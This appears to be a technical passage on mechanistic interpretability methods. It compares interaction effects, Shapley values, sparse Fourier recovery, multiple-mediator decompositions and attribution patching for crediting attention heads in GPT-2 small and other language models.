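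Averaging over prompt pairs can hide INTs of opposite sign. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' results for the indirect-object heads, the duplicate-token head L0H1 has a mean INT of 0.322, with a confidence interval that implies a standard deviation of about 0.56 across the 1,000 pairs. If the values are roughly normally distributed, INT is negative on more than a quarter of the pairs. The mean absolute INT would show how much interaction the average hides, and computing it requires no extra runs.

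### Shapley values

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a reward among players whose contributions depend on one another. The players join one at a time, each receives credit for the change it makes on joining, and the rule averages these credits over every possible order. With n players and a payoff V(S) for each group S, player i receives

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

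The sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size as S. In a network, V(S) is the output when the components in S have their values from the changed prompt and the others keep their baseline values.

Suppose the example head and its bypass are the only two players. The head adds 0.3 if it changes first and 1.8 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 1.05. The bypass adds 1.2 if it changes first and 2.7 if it changes second, so its share is 1.95. The head's share equals its NIE plus half of INT, which is also the midpoint between its restoration and removal effects.

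The shares always sum to the total effect, here 3.0. In any order of joining, the components' credits add up to the full change from the baseline output, so their averages do too. The sum is therefore no evidence that the components act separately. The component and its bypass each get half of the effect whether they combine as an AND, an OR or an independent sum. In the indirect-object circuit, the name mover L10H0 and the S-inhibition head L8H6 both get a share of 0.60. But L10H0 produces 0.82 by itself and removing it reduces the effect by only 0.38, while L8H6 produces nothing by itself and removing it reduces the effect by 1.21.

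The shares also depend on the choice of players. If each of the 26 circuit heads is paired with its own bypass in a separate two-player game, the heads' shares sum to 4.59, which is 125% of the total effect. In the earlier example with heads A, B and C, the three heads are the players and the rest of the network stays on the changed prompt. Each head's share is its own removal effect plus half of its cross-interaction with each of the other two heads and a third of the three-way term. The shares are 1.57, 0.57 and 0.47, and they sum to the joint effect of 2.6. Head A is the example head, so its share is 1.05 in the two-player game and 1.57 in the three-player game.

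Leaving out the three-way term gives 1.6, 0.6 and 0.5, which no longer sum to the joint effect. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses this truncated formula to choose which heads to prune from GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama. Its payoffs are entropies, which measure how varied the heads' attention patterns are. A low-scoring head has predictable or duplicated attention patterns, but the output may still depend on it.

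The rule can also be applied inside a head. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats the head's query, key and value as three players and runs the head with each taken from either of the two prompts. There are only eight combinations, so computing exact shares takes little compute. The shares again sum to the head's whole effect, and an effect that occurs only when both the query and the key change is split equally between them.

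### The cost of sampling Shapley values

Exact Shapley values for 144 heads would require 2^144 runs, or about 2 × 10^43, so researchers estimate them by sampling random orders of the heads. Each order takes about 143 runs and gives one estimate for every head.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) made Shapley values practical to estimate for image classifiers, with filters as the players. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters one at a time in random order and stopped once performance had collapsed, because the remaining filters could then contribute almost nothing. They also stopped sampling any filter that clearly belonged inside or outside the top 100. In a network with 2,976 filters, plain sampling took around 100,000 samples, while focusing on uncertain filters took fewer than 10,000 for most filters. In Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, removing the 10 with the highest values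 lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy, so the high-scoring filters were important as a set.

*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2024) scores the 144 heads in each of BERT and RoBERTa by how much they help to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It uses two shortcuts from *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022). The first stops removing heads in a sampled order once fewer than half remain. The second stops sampling a head once its sign is known with 90% confidence, which leaves the size of its value uncertain.

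A true Shapley value gives equal weight to groups of every size, but abandoning orders partway leaves only groups that contain most of the network, where a head's contribution resembles its removal effect. For the example head, this would raise the score from 1.05 towards 1.8. *Shapley Head Pruning* introduces this bias deliberately, which makes sense when the aim is to delete a few heads. But a head with working backups will then score too low, as it does under a single removal patch, and the shares no longer sum to the total.

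### Measuring the interactions directly

Dividing INT is unnecessary if one can find which components cause it. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and each pair needs one run with both heads removed. With the single removals and the two ordinary runs, a full scan of pairs takes 10,442 runs per prompt pair. Covering all triples would take another 487,344 runs.

Grouping components leaves far fewer combinations to measure. The seven functional groups of the indirect-object circuit have 128 combinations, enough to compute every interaction among the groups up to the seventh order, but not those within a group. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) takes this approach with two groups, a set of heads and a set of MLP neurons, in several medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect fell short of the sum of the separate effects by 1.8, out of about 7.6. The other models deviated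 by at most 0.36 in either direction, and the paper does not interpret these smaller deviations. The study made each measurement only once, so the AlphaMed-8B figure suggests redundancy but does not establish it.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* argues that one signed score per pair gives too little information. Its example is an output that equals 1 when an odd number of three inputs are 1. If the inputs not under study take random values, changing any two has no effect on the average output. Some pairwise indices are then zero, and others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as ±1/4. The zeros depend on this use of random values. With a fixed baseline of 0, as in patching, each input has an effect of 1, each pair an interaction of −2 and the triple an interaction of +4. The pair scores would then reveal an interaction, but adding them to the single-input effects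 without the three-way term would predict a joint effect of −3 instead of 1.

As an alternative, the paper reports how much a head's contribution varies across contexts. For ten heads of the indirect-object circuit, it computes the gain in logit difference from adding each head to every subset of the other nine.

| Head | Smallest gain | Gain with none of the other nine | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
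| L9H6 (name mover) | −1.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| L10H0 (name mover) | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0.78 |
| L8H6 (S-inhibition) | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.82 |
| L4H11 (previous-token) | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.44 |

The distance from the middle column down to the smallest gain counts as redundancy, and the distance up to the largest gain counts as synergy. A Shapley value would average all 512 gains into one number, which would hide that L9H6's effect ranges from slightly helpful to very harmful. However, each extreme comes from a single set of heads, which may be unusual.

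### Recovering a few large interactions

If most higher-order interactions are close to zero, the large ones can be found without testing every combination. *SPEX* (2025) does this by using techniques from coding theory to choose in advance which combinations of inputs to mask. It handles more than 1,000 inputs but can fail if the interactions are not sparse. It needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of 100 inputs.

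*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of runs by about a factor of ten. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues observed that large interactions are usually hierarchical, meaning that when a set of inputs interacts strongly, so do its smaller subsets. Their method runs the model on random combinations, fits a set of decision trees to the outputs, and computes the interactions from the trees. The trees learn hierarchical patterns easily but do worse in simulations where the interactions are sparse but not hierarchical, like the one in the three-input example above.

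The result is a list of Fourier coefficients, one for each set T of inputs that matters:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| f(S)

Here f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are active. For the example head and its bypass, the four outputs are 0.2, 0.5, 1.4 and 3.2. The coefficient for the head is (0.2 − 0.5 + 1.4 − 3.2)/4 = −0.525, and multiplying it by −2 gives the Shapley share of 1.05. The coefficient for the pair is (0.2 − 0.5 − 1.4 + 3.2)/4 = 0.375, and multiplying it by 4 gives the INT of 1.5. The same coefficients therefore give both the Shapley values and the interactions without further runs.

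Butler and colleagues applied the method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about US history, taking three layers at a time. They set heads to zero and measured accuracy. Using the estimated interactions to choose which heads to prune preserved more accuracy than using a linear model without interactions or taking the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions made up a larger share of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

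Such heads do not feed into one another, so their interaction must arise later, either in the computation that follows or in the output measure. Using accuracy as the measure probably contributes, because an answer changes from right to wrong only when another option overtakes it. Heads whose effects add on the logit scale can therefore interact on the accuracy scale. Repeating the experiment with logit differences would separate the two sources.

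The table compares the number of model runs needed for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on one prompt pair. The sparse estimate is based on the largest number of runs that Butler and colleagues tested, 8n·log₂(n) for n inputs.

| Method | Forward runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both patches for each head | 290 | NIE, TIE and INT |
| Sparse recovery | about 8,300 | the largest interactions, if sparse and hierarchical |
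| Scan of all pairs | 10,442 | every pairwise cross-interaction |
| Shapley values from 1,000 orders | about 143,000 | one approximate share per head |
| Every combination | about 2 × 10^43 | exact interactions of every order |

### Decompositions for several mediators

*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2015) addresses the same problem for pathways in the body, using the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure. Drinking may act through body mass, through the liver enzyme GGT, through body mass and then GGT, or through neither. The effect along each of these four paths depends on whether each of the other three carries its treated or untreated value, so it has 2³ = 8 versions. Choosing one version for each path gives 4,096 possible sums, of which 24 equal the total effect. Each of the 24 corresponds to a different order of switching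 on the four paths. For n mediators, the number of valid decompositions is (2ⁿ)!, or 40,320 for three mediators.

With one mediator, there are two valid decompositions, one assigning INT to the mediator and the other to the bypass. Daniel and colleagues call this choice "somewhat arbitrary" in many contexts and suggest averaging over all valid decompositions. For the example head and its bypass, this gives 1.05 and 1.95, the Shapley shares again. For two mediators, their weights are the Shapley weights for a game with four paths as players. They also advise reporting, along with the average, how much each effect varies across decompositions.

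*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* keeps the interactions as separate terms instead of averaging them. Three of the ten terms in its decomposition are reference interactions, which vanish if each head's reference value is its value on the baseline prompt. Computing the other seven takes eight runs. Suppose heads A and B from the earlier example are in the same layer, and that on the baseline prompt restoring B gives a logit difference of 0.3 and restoring both gives 0.7. In the table, "the rest" is everything except the two heads.

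| What has to change | Contribution |
|---|---|
| The rest only | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.3 |
| B only | 0.1 |
| A and the rest | 0.9 |
| B and the rest | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.1 |
| A, B and the rest | 0.5 |

The contributions sum to 3.0. They also split A's INT of 1.5 into 0.9 that does not involve B and 0.6 that does. That 0.6 is also part of B's INT of 0.8, so adding the two INTs would count it twice. GPT-2 small has 792 pairs of heads that share a layer, and computing this table for all of them would take 1,874 runs.

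Bellavia and Valeri published a different ten-part decomposition in 2018. When they measure the interaction between the treatment and one mediator, they fix the other mediator at a chosen value, whereas *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* leaves it at the value it would have without treatment. The untreated value suits an attention head better, because a chosen value such as zero may never occur in practice.

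If B is in a later layer than A, restoring A also changes B. Some of the effects then cannot be estimated from patient data, because A would need to have one value for B and another for the outcome at the same time. Path patching can give A both values in a network, so an experimenter can compute all 24 decompositions from 16 runs.

### Gradient shortcuts

Even two runs per component are too many for a network with millions of neurons. Attribution patching needs only two forward runs and one backward pass for all components at once. It multiplies each component's change by the gradient, or slope, of the output with respect to that component.

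What this estimates depends on where one takes the gradient. As in the derivation of the curvature formula, let g(u, v) be the output when the component has made a fraction u of its change and the bypass a fraction v. Vaidvanathan and colleagues write the two patch effects as integrals of a slope:

NIE = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂u (u, 0) du

TIE = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂u (u, 1) du

A gradient from the baseline run is the slope at u = 0 and v = 0, where the first integral starts, so it approximates the NIE. A gradient from the changed run is the slope at u = 1 and v = 1, where the second integral ends, so it approximates the TIE and includes an estimate of INT.

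Subtracting one estimate from the other does not isolate INT, because the slope also changes with the component's own value. Suppose the output is x + m², where x and m both go from 0 to 1. The two terms add, so both patches have an effect of 1 and INT is zero. But the slope with respect to m is 0 at the start and 2 at the end, so subtracting the estimates gives 2 instead of zero.

Two refinements address some of these errors. AtP*, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, recomputes the softmax when a query or key changes instead of extrapolating from its slope. It also repeats the backward pass, leaving out one layer's contribution each time, so that opposite effects are less likely to cancel. Integrated gradients average the slope over several points between the two states, which helps with thresholds that a single slope misses. If only the component moves along this path,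 its score converges on the NIE or the TIE, depending on the state of the bypass. If the component and its bypass move together in a straight line, their scores sum to the total effect, and when the output contains a simple product of the two, the component's score is NIE + INT/2, the same as its Shapley share.

Neither refinement can detect a dormant backup, which by definition has no effect in the intact network. When Gong and colleagues used the intact network to rank the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit, AtP* did best, with an AUC of 0.665, where 0.5 is chance. Attribution patching reached 0.650 and a version of integrated gradients 0.581. But when they compared AtP* scores from before and after removing the name movers, the AUC rose to 0.938, almost level with conditional co-ablation, which needs 284 exact evaluations for the 141 candidates. The low scores therefore came mostly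 from taking the gradient in the intact network, not from the gradient approximation itself.

### Nuisance or finding

The argument for eliminating interaction starts from the aim of describing a network as a set of parts, each with its own function. If a head's effect depends on what the other heads are doing, no single score describes its function. Vaidvanathan and colleagues accept that a truly modular description has to explain and control for interaction, but say that only a full search over combinations of components is guaranteed to do so. In the indirect-object task, two remedies that need less computation, using more similar prompts and ranking by restoration effects, each hid heads that belong to the circuit.

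Vaidvanathan and colleagues side with Ikram and VanderWeele, who treat mediated interaction as a finding. A large INT indicates that a head's importance depends on the prompt, and its sign can help researchers choose which joint patches to try next. But they do not claim that measuring INT removes the need to search over combinations. They note that the signs were interpretable in GPT-2 small because earlier work had established what the heads do. In a network whose functions are spread over many components, INT could mix several unidentified relationships.

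Both positions are right about part of the interaction. Some of it comes from the measurement, such as using accuracy or a ratio of probabilities as the output, or setting heads to values they never have. Researchers can avoid this part by choosing a better measure and better replacement values, and have little reason to report it as a fact about the network. The rest is a property of the network on those prompts, and omitting it changes the conclusions, as it does for L8H6.

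Shapley shares are reasonable for dividing credit when the shares must sum to the total, but they do not predict the effect of deleting a set of heads. Measuring that effect requires running the network with the whole set deleted, which takes one run per prompt.
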